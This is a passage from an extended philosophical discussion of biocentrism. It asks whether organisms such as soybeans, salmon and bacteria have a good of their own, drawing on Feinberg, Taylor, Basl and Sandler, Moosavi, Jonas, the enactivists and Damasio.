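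Chinook salmon raise a further difficulty. They usually die after spawning, but some males raised in hatcheries recover and spawn a second or even a third time. If dying after spawning is part of the chinook's form of life, these fish are defective, although they have lived longer and bred more often than other chinook. A neo-Aristotelian can answer that not every typical feature sets a standard. Foot's example was the blue patch on a blue tit's head, which she assumed played no part in the bird's life. Perhaps dying after spawning sets no standard either. But then we need to know what a feature must contribute to in order to set one. If the answer is the animal's survival and reproduction, the standard again depends on two goals that can conflict.

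Members of a species also vary too much for a single description to fit them all. Some populations of Atlantic salmon breed only once, while in others a substantial minority return to breed again. Wheeler discusses an objection, due mainly to the philosopher Elliott Sober, that if Darwinian biology is right, there is no natural way of being a salmon from which individual fish depart. He suggests that research on how organisms organise themselves during development might still support an Aristotelian view. Even if it did, a standard for the species would not automatically be a standard for how well an individual is doing, as the wolf example shows.

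### What the facts leave open

Canada has a larger area than India but a smaller population, so the question of which country is bigger has no single answer. The size of countries still isn't arbitrary, because both are bigger than Belgium by either measure.

Claims about what is good for an organism seem to be in a similar position. Acid in a river is bad for a sockeye on its way to spawn, whether its good consists in surviving, in reproducing or in living as sockeye live. The same is true of most harms that concern biocentrists, such as poisoning a young tree. These measures give different answers when an organism can live longer only by having fewer offspring. Facts about the soybean determine how much longer it will live without its pods and how many beans it will lose, but not which outcome is better for it.

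So claims about an organism's good still aren't arbitrary in the way claims about a stone's good are, but the conflict does weaken the second step of the argument, which held that facts about the organism determine its goals. Those facts seem to determine a list of goals without fully ranking them. Holm and Nolt supply a ranking by counting only survival, but unless they can point to something about the plant that justifies this, the ranking comes from their definitions. The disagreement about levels of selection is more serious, because it affects which things have goals as well as how to rank those goals.

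A biocentrist might reply that human well-being is no more determinate than a plant's. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether it consists in pleasure, achievement or something else, yet few of them conclude that what is good for a person is arbitrary. But a woman whose pregnancy would endanger her life can consider how much she wants a child and how much risk she will accept, and her answer is at least evidence of what would be better for her. A soybean has no preference between a longer life and more beans, so a biocentrist who wants to rank them has to base the ranking on some other fact about the plant.

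## Whose goals they are

Even if a biocentrist found a way to rank a soybean's goals, someone could still doubt that the goals belong to the soybean. A farmer planted it because she wanted beans. Her tractor also needs certain things to work, but few people think the tractor itself benefits from getting them.

### The plant and the car

In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, the philosopher of law Joel Feinberg (1974) argued that only beings with interests can have rights. People may have a duty to keep the Taj Mahal in good repair, but they owe that duty to those who value the building, which has no welfare of its own. Feinberg explained that "mere things" have no wishes, drives or aims, nor even "latent tendencies, direction of growth, and natural fulfillments". He thought that interests must somehow be made up of these. A dog has appetites and simple purposes, so a trustee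 who manages money left to a dog is looking after the dog's interests.

Feinberg did not think that plants have interests, even though a seedling seems to have a direction of growth if anything does. As Holm reports, he accepted that people often call sunlight and water good for plants, but he thought that a plant needs water only in the sense that a car needs fuel. Water lets the plant grow, as fuel lets the car run, but neither benefits. Plants have functions, he wrote, but these "are assigned by human interests, not their own". He also believed that having interests requires some awareness, which would exclude plants. That requirement is hard to reconcile with including a direction of growth among the materials of an interest.

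The claim about functions fits soybeans better than it fits the weeds among them. Nobody assigned a function to the roots of a self-seeded dandelion, yet they take up water just as the soybean's roots do. But the comparison with cars doesn't depend on that claim, and Holm quotes a version from the philosopher Peter Singer (1979) that leaves it out. On Singer's view, saying that watering is in a tree's interests means only that the tree needs water to go on living and growing normally, just as a car needs regular lubrication to run properly. Singer's version raises the same difficulty as the organizational account, which didn't show that surviving is good for a tree.

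### Original and derivative goals

In *Respect for Nature*, Paul Taylor replied to the comparison by calling a machine's goals "derivative" and a living thing's goals "original". McShane explains the reasoning with a car's oil pump, which circulates oil so that the engine doesn't overheat. If the pump fails, the driver is worse off, because what is good for a car depends on how people want to use it or what condition they want it in. What is good for a dandelion doesn't depend on anyone's wishes in this way.

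Calling a goal derivative could mean at least three different things:

- Someone else's intentions explain why the thing has the goal.
- The thing exists because someone else wanted to use it.
- The goal counts as a goal only because it serves someone else's ends.

Basl and Sandler distinguished two senses in which a goal can be derivative, one concerning explanation and the other use, and argued that neither helps Taylor. Moosavi proposed a third, which concerns what makes something a goal at all. An ordinary thermostat's goal is derivative in all three senses, while a wild bacterium's goals seem to be derivative in none. To find out which sense matters, we need cases where a goal is derivative in some senses but not in others.

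### Parents, breeders and engineers

Basl and Sandler imagine parents who can use genetics and upbringing to steer their children towards particular careers. One couple wants their daughter to become a musician, and she grows up wanting that too and works hard at it. A full explanation of her ambition would have to mention her parents' intentions, but the ambition is still hers. Many parents influence their children's goals in less extreme ways, and we don't usually conclude that the children have no goals of their own.

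A critic could answer that the ambition is the daughter's because she has a mind and has made it her own, which a thermostat cannot do. Basl and Sandler therefore describe a minimal bacterium. Engineers have given it only the genes it needs to survive, repair itself and reproduce, and they intended it to have all of these ends. Without food, it would starve as a wild bacterium would, and Basl and Sandler see no reason to call starvation bad only for the wild one.

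Biologists have come close to making such a cell. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a copy of the genome of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* from chemicals and put it into a living cell in place of the cell's own genome. In 2016 the institute reported a version that could grow and divide with only 473 genes. These cells took much of their design from nature, but it is hard to see why that should affect whether a cell can benefit from food. This argument will persuade only people who already think that starving is bad for wild bacteria. A sentientist will say that starving is bad for neither wild bacteria nor synthetic ones.

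Some organisms exist because people wanted to use them. Breeders developed some dogs to catch rats and others to herd sheep. A broken leg makes a sheepdog less useful to the shepherd, but it is also bad for the dog. To avoid relying on the dog's pain, Basl and Sandler add the example of blueberry bushes bred for larger crops and better fruit. Alkaline soil reduces the crop, but it also slows the bushes' growth and makes them less resistant to disease. If that would be bad for a wild bush, it seems equally bad for a cultivated one.

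Breeding also makes it difficult to separate the ends that people gave an organism from those that evolution gave it. Holstein cows produce far more milk than their calves need. In *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, Kingma argues that attracting human help is a biological function of the milk. She rejects the view that only the calf's share has a biological function and the rest serves the farmer. She compares the milk to nectar, which takes energy to make but attracts pollinators. By producing so much milk, Holsteins have gained protection and help with breeding from people, and have outcompeted other cows as a result. Kingma concludes that selection by people is one form of natural selection.

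Kingma extends this argument to organisms that never reproduce. Growers produce seedless watermelons by crossing two parent lines that have seeds, and they repeat the cross because people enjoyed earlier seedless melons. Seedlessness passes from one generation of melons to the next through the growers' knowledge of how to produce it. She argues that even a cell assembled from chemicals could have biological functions in this way, since its makers would have copied and improved earlier prototypes. Basl and Holm both deny that such functions would be biological.

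If Kingma is right, the functions of organisms and those of artifacts lie on a continuum, because car designers also copy what worked in earlier cars. Varner could not then exclude machines simply by saying that natural selection didn't produce them. Moosavi objects more directly that Varner never explains why selection by nature should give something a good of its own when selection by people does not.

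But the Holstein also shows that a trait can have a function and still be hard on the animal. A vet told Kingma that farmers have bred these cows "to the brink of physiological collapse". Their high yield explains why there are so many of them, but that doesn't make a high yield good for each cow.

### Artifacts with a good of their own

Basl and Sandler argued that if an organism's ends can be its own even though people designed it for their own use, the same must be true of an artifact. Earlier biocentrists had tried to avoid this conclusion. A wheelbarrow, for example, has two handles about three feet apart because somebody chose that arrangement for a purpose. The wheelbarrow therefore has ends under Basl's definition, once he extends it to design, and whatever promotes those ends is good for it.

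Basl and Sandler looked for another difference that would exclude artifacts. Organisms respond to disturbances and repair themselves, but a computer also speeds up its fan when its processor gets hot, and it can isolate files that contain a virus. They add that organisms might have evolved without self-repair if it had brought no advantage.

To make their conclusion easier to accept, they describe a world in which humans have died out. They think it would still be bad for a cast-iron pan to sit in water and for a car to rust. But if an iron meteorite were rusting in the same puddle as the pan, few people would say that anything bad was happening to the meteorite. The only relevant difference seems to be that people once wanted to cook with the pan, which suggests that the pan's good still depends on human purposes, even after humans are gone. Moosavi similarly thinks that when people call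 handwashing good for a knife, they usually mean that it is good for how the knife works.

McShane offers a counterexample to Basl's view. She imagines designing a car with a button whose purpose is to blow the car up. On Basl's account, achieving that purpose is good for the car, but McShane points out that if anything is bad for a car, blowing it up is. She objects that, on this account, a designer could never build something with a feature meant to harm it, because whatever the designer intended would count as a benefit. Her argument doesn't depend on cars having a welfare.

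Basl might reply that the car is also for carrying people, so exploding is good for it in one way and bad in another. That reply doesn't work for a firework, which is made only to explode. The problem also remains if we look at which designs succeed instead of what the designer intended. McShane supposes that her car becomes popular and other manufacturers copy the button because it blows cars up. The explosions would then explain why later cars have the button, but wouldn't benefit those cars.

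Kingma discusses the possibility of engineers designing a synthetic organism to model a fatal disease. The organism would be doing what they designed it to do as it got sicker. Yet its cells would also be repairing their membranes and replacing their proteins, and a biocentrist can say that the disease is bad for the organism because it defeats that work. An ordinary car has no comparable activity of its own. Its oil pump protects the engine, but only because drivers want the engine to last.

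### Who benefits

Basl assumes that if something has an end, that same thing benefits when the end is achieved. Moosavi thinks this is a mistake. The purpose of an exercise routine can be to make someone fitter, but the person benefits, not the routine. Similarly, eyes are for seeing, but it is the animal that benefits from sight. She thinks that to find out what has a good of its own, we must ask whose ends give the function its point.

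A car makes noise and pollutes the air as well as carrying people. Carrying people is its function partly because people want that effect. Suppose a car came into existence by chance in a world without people. Its engine might run, but Moosavi argues that the car wouldn't be supposed to do anything, so a breakdown wouldn't be a failure. She calls a car's ends derivative because nothing it does would count as a function without some connection to people's ends, not because people caused it to exist.

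The ends of an organism's parts are derivative in the same sense. The heart's function is to pump blood because doing so serves the animal's ends, such as staying alive, but the animal's survival is an end even if it serves no one else. Moosavi uses a Merino sheep to show that one organism can have ends of both kinds. Breeders developed its long wool for textiles, so providing wool is one of its ends only because people want wool. Maintaining itself, developing and reproducing would still be its ends if nobody did.

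McShane considers a similar test for whether a thing has a good of its own. We imagine that nothing else has interests or preferences, and ask whether anything could still be good for the thing. Cars fail this test, but she thinks some trees would partly fail it too. Certain soils are bad for them only because those soils are bad for rhizobia, bacteria that live among the roots and supply nitrogen. She worries that such tests treat organisms that depend heavily on one another as if they were cars. People who depend on others for survival don't have weaker interests for that reason, and ethicists usually think their interests are stronger.

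Moosavi's distinction suggests an answer. The soil harms the tree by killing the bacteria, so the tree depends on them causally. But losing nitrogen is bad for the tree because the tree itself needs nitrogen to grow, and it would be just as bad if the bacteria had no interests. Without people, by contrast, there would be no reason to call one condition of a car better than another.

### Moosavi's argument

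Moosavi argues from Bedau's claim that purposes presuppose something good. On the value-based account of function, which Bedau and the philosopher Peter McLaughlin defend, anyone who says that the heart's function is to pump blood assumes that pumping is good for someone or something. Without that assumption, we could say that a heart had stopped, but not that it had failed. Larry Wright himself later accepted a value-based view.

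Her argument then runs as follows:

1. Living organisms are goal-directed, functionally organized systems.
2. Ascribing a function presupposes that something with a good of its own benefits when the function succeeds.
3. At least some functions of an organism's parts don't depend on the ends or interests of anything outside the organism.
4. The beneficiary of those functions therefore can't be outside the organism, so it must be the organism itself.
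5. So living organisms have a good of their own.

Moosavi treats a function as evidence that there is already something that can benefit. She doesn't think that functions create interests, just as a doctor who infers an infection from a fever doesn't think that the fever caused it. This is how Moosavi avoids her own objection to deriving an organism's good from past causes.

The argument also leads to the conclusion about machines that biocentrists wanted. A thermostat's parts have functions, but these benefit the people in the room, so there is no reason to suppose that they benefit the thermostat as well. She believes the same approach can deal with flames, hurricanes and ecosystems.

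The claim that every function has a beneficiary is the most disputed part of the argument, as Moosavi recognises. A biologist might say that the male redback's flip into the female's mouth functions to increase the number of eggs he fertilises, without believing that being eaten is good for him. Moosavi notes that many philosophers of biology accept several notions of function, each useful for different explanations. If the biologist is using the selected-effect notion, the function doesn't need a beneficiary. If the argument uses only the value-based notion, it has to show that organisms have functions in that sense, and the success of evolutionary explanations doesn't show this.

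It also doesn't follow that the organism itself benefits from a function just because nothing outside it does. The t haplotype spreads through biased transmission, though it harms the mouse that carries it. If this transmission has a function, the mouse probably isn't the beneficiary, but nothing outside the mouse needs to benefit either. Moosavi could reply that a gene has no good of its own, so the transmission has no function in her sense. That seems reasonable, but then we have to decide which things can benefit before we know which effects are functions.

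The argument may therefore seem circular, because it appears to assume the good that it is supposed to establish. Moosavi admits that the objection has some force but gives two replies. First, philosophers of biology debate the nature of functions largely without reference to environmental ethics, and they can have reasons to accept the value-based account that don't depend on a view about what we owe to trees. The example of the stick pinned by its own backwash provides one such reason. Second, the account implies only that every function has some beneficiary. Showing that the beneficiary is the organism requires further premises.

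These replies show that someone could accept the premises without first accepting the conclusion. But Feinberg could agree that functions require a beneficiary and use that claim against biocentrism. If only beings with some awareness can benefit, a tree's roots can have a function only when they serve such a being. This is close to what he said about plants, and it amounts to denying that the roots have functions of their own. Moosavi points out that we would still think of a tree as goal-directed in a world without people. Most of us probably would, but we could be responding to how the tree grows and regulates itself, without assuming that anything benefits.

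She accepts that her argument can't show, from descriptive facts alone, which things have interests or what those interests are. It shows that anyone who already ascribes value-based functions to organisms is committed to ascribing interests to them too. Someone who doubts that trees have such functions can decline to ascribe them and so avoid the commitment.

### Natural selection as the designer

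Feinberg compared plants to cars because he thought that neither had a good of its own. Dennett argued more broadly in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) that all organisms, including people, are in effect artifacts designed by natural selection. His subject was meaning more than welfare. He denied that human thoughts have the special status many philosophers gave them. Those philosophers believed that thoughts are about things in their own right, whereas words and the states of machines are about things only because of how people use them.

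One of Dennett's examples is a device in an American drinks machine that detects quarters. It responds in the same way to a Panamanian quarter-balboa, and in the United States accepting one is a mistake. If the owners move the machine to Panama to detect quarter-balboas, accepting those coins becomes correct and accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing inside the device has changed. Its purpose depends on what people have chosen it to do, and Dennett thought that an organism's purposes depend in a similar way on what natural selection has favoured.

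Dennett then imagined a person who wants to sleep until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect the capsule they sleep in. Nobody can foresee every danger over such a long period, so the robot has to find its own energy, avoid threats and revise its plans. All of its goals still derive from the sleeper's wish to survive. Dennett borrowed Dawkins's picture of organisms as survival machines for their genes and argued that our goals are derivative in the same way, because we exist to preserve our genes. On this argument, nothing has original goals in the way Taylor supposed organisms do.

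If "original" means that a goal has no source outside the thing that has it, Dennett seems to be right. Bacteria didn't choose to seek sugar, and natural selection explains why they do. But the daughter who wants to be a musician also got her goal from elsewhere, and it is still hers. Natural selection is even less likely to own the goals it explains than her parents are to own hers, because it has no intentions. Dennett accepted that it has none, although he often called it "Mother Nature" and wrote about what it had designed things to do.

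His argument has less force against Moosavi, whose question is who benefits. Nothing is good or bad for natural selection, so it has no interests for a bacterium's goals to serve. Organisms pass on their genes, but it is doubtful that a stretch of DNA gains anything when there are more copies of it. A biocentrist can't say this is because DNA has no feelings or wants, since that would rule out bacteria too. The biocentrist needs another difference, such as the fact that a cell repairs and replaces its own parts, while DNA on its own does neither. Whether the goals are the bacterium's own would then depend on self-maintenance again.

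### The bacterium without us

Since the 1980s, drug companies have used *E. coli* with an added human gene to make insulin for people with diabetes. Producing insulin is a derivative end in Moosavi's sense, because it is an end only insofar as people need insulin. If a cure for diabetes made the insulin useless, producing it would only use up the bacterium's energy. Taking in sugar and rebuilding its membrane would still serve their purpose.

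A thermostat in an abandoned house might also keep running until the fuel ran out, but once the people had left permanently, no setting would be better than another.

Taylor is still right that what the bacterium does to stay alive doesn't depend on our purposes in the way that the thermostat's setting does. This is true whether or not people designed the bacterium, and whether or not natural selection explains its behaviour. Feinberg was therefore wrong to say that human interests determine all of a plant's functions. But a river would also flow to the sea if there were no people, and it doesn't follow that reaching the sea is good for the river. The bacterium's goals could likewise be independent of ours without their achievement benefiting anything.

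## What it means for something to matter to an organism

A bacterium has to work constantly to stay alive, whereas a river does nothing to keep itself flowing. Some philosophers, following Hans Jonas, argue that the bacterium's work amounts to a kind of concern for its own life. If they are right, sugar helps keep the bacterium alive and also matters to it, as the fourth step of the biocentrist's argument requires.

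### Three senses of "matters"

Someone who says that a thing matters to an organism may mean any of the following:

- It affects whether the organism persists (the survival sense).
- It is good or bad for the organism (the welfare sense).
- The organism feels it or cares about it (the felt sense).

Air matters to a choking woman in all of these senses, because she will die without it, dying is bad for her, and she is terrified. But something can matter in one sense and not in another. Carbon monoxide has no smell and does not cause a feeling of suffocation, so it can kill someone in her sleep without her feeling anything wrong. A feeding tube may keep a permanently unconscious patient alive for years, though many people doubt that it does him any good. The result of a football match matters to a fan who cares about it, even though it does not affect her survival.

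The argument about simple organisms often begins with the survival sense and ends with the felt sense. On this argument, a bacterium falls apart unless it keeps working, so its existence is always at stake. What is at stake for it must matter to it, so it is concerned about its own existence. The phrase "at stake" makes this change of meaning easy to miss. A sandcastle's existence is at stake when the tide comes in, but only in the sense that it may not last. To reach the conclusion, we would also have to show that lasting is good for the bacterium and that the bacterium in some way cares.

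### Jonas on having to keep going

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas started his account of life from metabolism. Fuel passes through an engine without becoming part of it, but an organism builds itself out of its food and gradually replaces its own materials. Its identity therefore can't consist in the matter it contains at any moment. Jonas compared the organism to the crest of a wave, which keeps its form while water passes through it.

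An organism therefore doesn't depend on any particular matter, but it always needs new matter. Jonas concluded that even a single cell has an "absolute interest" in its own continuation, and that value and a subjective point of view begin with metabolism. Thompson (2022) explains in *Could All Life Be Sentient?* that Jonas took this interest to be part of the way an organism exists, not a separate psychological state.

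Jonas used this idea against Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's feedback account of purpose, which he thought left out appetite. A fox may see a rabbit and be able to run, but it won't give chase unless it wants something. A torpedo has sensors and a rudder but wants nothing. Jonas also pointed out that a machine exists whether or not it is running. A household can switch off its thermostat in May and find it unchanged in October. An organism has to keep going because its existence consists in its activity.

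This last contrast is less sharp than Jonas made it. Some bacteria form spores that survive for years with almost no detectable metabolism, and dried tardigrades, animals less than a millimetre long, revive in water. It would be strange to say that a spore is concerned for its existence while it does nothing to maintain it, even though, as a defender of Jonas can point out, it exists only because an active cell made it and must become active again before it can grow or repair itself.

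Even for an active cell, Jonas's description of metabolism supports only the survival sense of mattering. Thompson asks why having to maintain itself should make something feel anything, and finds no answer in Jonas.

Jonas had another argument, which he summed up by saying that only life can know life. He imagined a God who knew nothing but mathematical physics. This God would see an amoeba as molecules obeying laws and would not recognise an individual trying to stay alive. We recognise one because we are living bodies ourselves and know need from our own experience. Thompson relied on this argument in his earlier book *Mind in Life* (2007), and he still thinks it can justify attributing some feeling of being alive to all organisms, provided one rejects the assumption that every question about life must be posed in the terms of natural science.

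Jonas may be right about how we come to see other things as alive, but if we use our own lives to understand an amoeba's, we still have to work out which features the two share. For example, we know from our own experience what it is like to see, but many organisms have no eyes. Thompson accepts that the argument doesn't settle scientific questions, such as whether a swimming bacterium senses its own movement.

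### Self-production and self-affirmation

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a definition of life that later gave Jonas's followers a biological theory to work with. They called living things autopoietic, or self-producing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that meets two conditions:

- The processes continually regenerate the network that produces them.
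- In doing so, they mark the system off from its surroundings as a distinct unit.

The standard example is a cell. Reactions inside it make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. This is close to what organizational theorists call closure, but it also requires the system to produce its own boundary.

Maturana and Varela originally thought that purposes and values belonged to an observer's description, and that self-production did not give cells purposes. Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) reject treating organisms only "as if" they had purposes, and describe them as subjects whose purposes depend on values they encounter in making their living.

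Weber and Varela combined the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, with Jonas's philosophy. A cell that produces itself also distinguishes itself from its surroundings. It needs some things from those surroundings, so they are not neutral for it. Weber and Varela saw self-production as a kind of self-affirmation, in which other things are good or bad for the cell depending on whether they help or threaten its continuation. They concluded that even the simplest organism has a subjective perspective.

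Thompson has illustrated the idea with sucrose, which is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. This is true whatever an observer thinks. But petrol is likewise fuel only in relation to certain engines, and few people conclude that petrol has value for an engine.

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, press this objection against enactivism, the approach to life and mind that grew out of Varela's work. Enactivists often point out that what a bacterium senses depends on how it moves, and vice versa. Villalobos and Ward agree, but they deny that such a loop is directed at anything, because a circle has no beginning, end or direction. An observer stands in the part of the loop between an animal's movements and its senses, and so tends to see the animal as directed towards that part.

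Enactivists also stress that a bacterium responds to only some features of its surroundings. Villalobos and Ward reply that the same is true of a candle flame, which burns with oxygen but not with argon. Water in a mug takes up material from tea leaves but not from the bag, and a chair's fabric changes shape with the sitter's weight but not with his hair colour. None of these things has a point of view. Villalobos and Ward allow that a loop and a selective response might together be enough for one, but think enactivists need to explain why, when neither is enough alone.

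The comparison with a circle fits sensing and moving better than it fits metabolism. A cell makes its own membrane, so the difference between the cell and its surroundings doesn't depend on where an observer stands. But a boundary doesn't give a thing a direction or make anything good for it, and Villalobos and Ward are right to ask what does. Their article leaves aside adaptivity, which is probably the enactivists' best answer.

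### Better and worse while still alive

In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that self-production is not enough to give an organism a perspective on its surroundings. He shared Weber and Varela's aim, but he noticed that self-production, or autopoiesis, is all or nothing, because a network either regenerates itself or doesn't. Suppose one cell has enough energy in reserve for ten hours and another for ten minutes. Both are producing themselves, so both meet the definition equally well. An observer can work out that the second is nearer to death, but self-production alone does not make its situation worse for the cell itself, and once the reserve runs out, there is no longer a cell for things to go badly for.

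This is a serious gap, because most harms do not kill at once. A weak poison may slow a cell's reactions without stopping them, and anyone who thinks the poison is bad for the cell needs to explain how a living cell can be doing better or worse. Di Paolo also saw that surviving a disturbance isn't the same as responding to it. A cell with a thick wall may survive a change in salinity without doing anything in response.

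Di Paolo's remedy was adaptivity. An organism is adaptive if, at least when it is close enough to the limits of its survival, it registers whether it is moving towards or away from them and acts in ways that tend to turn it back. The direction of change is as important as the distance from the limits. A cell with 60 units of energy that loses two a minute will run out in half an hour, so it is in more danger than a cell with 20 units that gains one a minute. An adaptive cell registers that it is losing energy and does something that slows the loss or turns it into a gain.

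Enactivists usually illustrate adaptivity with *E. coli* in a sugar gradient. The bacterium turns more often when the sugar concentration falls, so it changes course well before it starves. Varela called this kind of activity "sense-making", meaning that an organism's need to keep itself going gives its surroundings significance, as places to approach or avoid.

The example fits the definition less well than it seems to, because the sugar receptors detect what is outside the cell rather than the cell's own condition. They can therefore lead the bacterium towards chemicals it can't use. Another receptor, Aer, fits the definition better. It responds to changes in the reactions that supply the cell with energy, and helps the bacterium move to places where those reactions run well. In 2010, Matthew Egbert, Xabier Barandiaran and Di Paolo built a computer model of a bacterium whose metabolism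 controls its swimming directly. The simulated cell's response to a chemical depends on how the chemical affects its metabolism, so it doesn't need a special receptor for each kind of food.

Adaptivity goes some way towards meeting Villalobos and Ward's demand. A candle flame that runs short of oxygen shrinks, but nothing in it registers the shortage and acts to end it. A cell's response, by contrast, does have a direction, which is away from the limits of its own survival. It also gives a clear sense in which a living cell's condition can get worse, and the cell itself registers the change. (A robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low passes a simple version of the same test, though it does not produce itself.)

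It is less clear that adaptivity makes anything good. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, argues that enactivists' norms only rule states out. The limits of survival determine which states an organism must avoid, but they give no reason to call one state within those limits better than another. On this account, a cell with ample sugar is doing no worse than one with twice as much, and an otter that slides down a muddy bank for fun gains nothing from it.

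Barrett argues that Di Paolo's definition has an awkward consequence. Adaptive regulation begins near the limits, so whatever an organism does safely inside them seems not to count as behaviour. The account also doesn't explain growth and learning well. An organism may be better organised after recovering from a disturbance than it was before, but on this account it was aiming only to restore itself, so the improvement is luck.

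Barrett also doubts the inference, which Weber and Varela took from Jonas, that because an organism is precarious, it positively values itself. An organism is precarious, in the enactivists' sense, because its processes would run down outside the network that sustains them. This explains why it must keep avoiding certain conditions, but it doesn't show that the organism affirms its own existence or that anything beyond mere persistence is worth having. Barrett thinks enactivists may have to revise their basic idea of value, though he recognises that a richer one could conflict with their view that an organism's norms come only from its self-maintenance.

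A biocentrist could accept part of this objection, because much moral concern is about preventing harm, and an account that covered only harms would still apply to poisoned trees. But even that account assumes that survival is good for the organism, which adaptivity does not show. If survival is good for a bacterium, then a falling energy supply is bad for it. The bacterium's ability to detect the fall and swim away does not show that survival is good for it, and neither did its need for an intact membrane.

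### Whether all life feels

Enactivists would not need that assumption if they could show that bacteria feel. Hardly anyone disputes that a creature has something to lose if it feels distress when its energy runs low. Thompson, who helped to develop enactivism with Varela, examines whether the theory supports the conclusion that bacteria feel. He defines sentience as the ability to have feelings, which are pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral. Biopsychism, a term from the nineteenth-century biologist Ernst Haeckel, is the view that every organism is sentient. Thompson uses "zoopsychism" for the view that only animals are.

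He reconstructs the enactivist case for biopsychism roughly as follows:

1. Anything that maintains itself in precarious conditions and is adaptive engages in sense-making.
2. Every living thing meets this description.
3. Sense-making involves feeling attracted to some things and repelled by others.
4. So every living thing feels.

The third premise is the doubtful one. "Attracted" can describe a person's feelings or a bacterium's direction of travel, and we can suppose without contradiction that an organism approaches food without feeling anything. If receptors and chemical signals explain the approach, we don't need to assume feelings as well. Thompson adds that immune systems and insect colonies are also plausible examples of sense-making, yet few people think of them as individuals that feel.

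Varela himself was unsure. In a 1987 conversation with the Dalai Lama, he said that an amoeba seeks some things and avoids others much as a cat does, and is sentient in that sense, but that he would not say it was conscious of pain or pleasure. The biologist Lynn Margulis went further and held that every cell is conscious, describing consciousness in its simplest form as awareness of the outside world. If awareness means only that a cell responds to its surroundings, her claim is easy to accept, but it isn't about feeling.

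The psychologist Arthur Reber and the cell biologist František Baluška have tried to supply the missing evidence by arguing that without feeling, behaviour could only be fixed and reflex-like, and that the earliest cells could not have coped with a changing environment in that way. However, much of the flexible behaviour in bacteria has a known mechanism. For example, enzymes add small chemical groups to the receptors of *E. coli* and remove them again, which lets the bacterium adjust to a steady level of sugar and stay sensitive to further changes. Feeling might still accompany this process, but the flexibility alone is not a reason to think so.

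Reber and Baluška also cite anaesthetics as evidence of feeling. Drugs that make people unconscious stop plants and single-celled organisms, such as paramecia, from responding to stimuli. But these drugs affect cells in many ways, and a cell could stop responding because its membrane no longer worked properly, whether or not it had any feelings.

If every cell feels, we also need to know how the feelings of cells relate to those of the body they make up. A human body has about 30 trillion cells, and nobody is aware of the feelings of a single liver cell. Reber and Baluška suggest that each cell keeps its own sentience while contributing to that of the whole. Thompson compares this to Leibniz's example of the sea, in which we hear the roar but can't pick out the sound of each wave. The comparison makes the idea easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that cells feel.

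The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka make the most developed case for limiting sentience to some animals. They looked for an ability that only a conscious creature could have, and settled on what they call unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn what a new combination of sights and smells predicts, even if the outcome comes after a delay. It can build further associations on that one, and revise them when something that used to be good becomes bad. They find this kind of learning in most vertebrates, in octopuses and their relatives, and in some insects, including honeybees, but not in nematode worms.

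Ginsburg and Jablonka don't claim that every conscious creature learns in this way, so their proposal could show that a bee is conscious but not that a nematode isn't. Critics also question the list of abilities they start from, which includes selective attention. Ginsburg and Jablonka think scientists would agree that these abilities are together enough for consciousness. The abilities accompany consciousness in people, but that doesn't show that consciousness consists in having them, and they seem to have more to do with thinking than with feeling pleasure or pain.

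Godfrey-Smith believes that sentience comes in degrees, which makes it harder to say where it stops. In *Metazoa* (2020) he nevertheless decided against attributing it to bacteria, because feeling did not seem to be involved in what they do or how they do it. Thompson had the opposite impression after Margulis showed him her films of microbes. Neither impression is good evidence, since people also see intentions in triangles moving on a screen.

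Thompson thinks the two sides are caught in a circle. We can't find out which organisms feel without a well-tested theory of feeling, and we can't test a theory without knowing which organisms feel. He judges both the case for biopsychism and the case for preferring zoopsychism to be inconclusive. He adds that it would be legitimate to assume that all life feels and see whether the assumption leads to new models and experiments. If it did, that would count in its favour.

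The evidence doesn't settle whether bacteria feel anything, but that doesn't make the two answers equally likely. Each of us knows of at least one case of feeling, our own, and it depends heavily on a brain. Other mammals have similar brains and behave similarly when injured, so we can infer with some confidence that they feel too. This inference gets weaker as the similarities become fewer, and bacteria have very few of them. A biocentrist whose argument requires bacteria to feel something therefore has to offer more than the fact that nobody has ruled it out.

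### Damasio on feelings and homeostasis

The neurologist Antonio Damasio connects feeling with self-regulation more directly than Jonas did. In *The Strange Order of Things* (2018) he describes feelings as the mental expression of homeostasis. On his account, an animal's nervous system continually monitors the inside of its body, including its temperature, chemistry, and the state of its gut and muscles, and feelings are the animal's experience of these conditions. They tend to be pleasant when regulation is going well and unpleasant when it isn't, so a thirsty or feverish animal has a reason to change its behavior.

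Damasio thinks that homeostasis can occur without feeling, and so that feeling is not simply what homeostasis is like from the inside. On his view, bacteria sense and respond to their surroundings and regulate themselves very well, but have no feelings because they have no nervous system with which to form mental images of their own condition. He thinks life had been regulating itself for billions of years before anything felt.

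In 2014 Damasio, Norman Cook and Gil Carvalho also proposed that sentience begins in single nerve cells, with the electrical shock a cell undergoes when the voltage across its membrane suddenly reverses. Thompson replies that other cells can be excited in this way too, since plants, paramecia and bacteria also use electrical signals. If excitability were enough for feeling, feeling would not distinguish animals from other organisms. Damasio could respond that it takes many connected cells to form an image of the body's condition, but then excitability alone explains less than the proposal suggests.

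If Damasio is right about the link between feeling and homeostasis, the same stimulus should feel different when the body's needs change. In 1971 the physiologist Michel Cabanac reported that it does. He had people sit in a bath that made them too hot or too cold, then dip a hand in water at various temperatures. The same cold water felt pleasant to overheated people and unpleasant to chilled people.

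In a brain-imaging study published in 2000, Damasio and his colleagues tested whether changes in the body come before feelings. Volunteers recalled emotional episodes from their lives and signalled when they began to feel the emotion. Their skin and heart rate changed before they signalled, and activity changed in brain regions that receive information from the body while they felt the emotion. This fits the theory that feelings register changes in the body. But people always signal a little after a feeling begins, so the bodily changes may not have come before the feeling itself.

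People with damaged spinal cords are a harder test of Damasio's theory, because they lose many of the signals between body and brain. On his account, we might expect their feelings to fade. Some early interviews suggested that they did, but later studies mostly found that their emotions remained strong. Damasio can point out that information still reaches the brain through the bloodstream and the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to know which signals remained and whether feelings changed with them.

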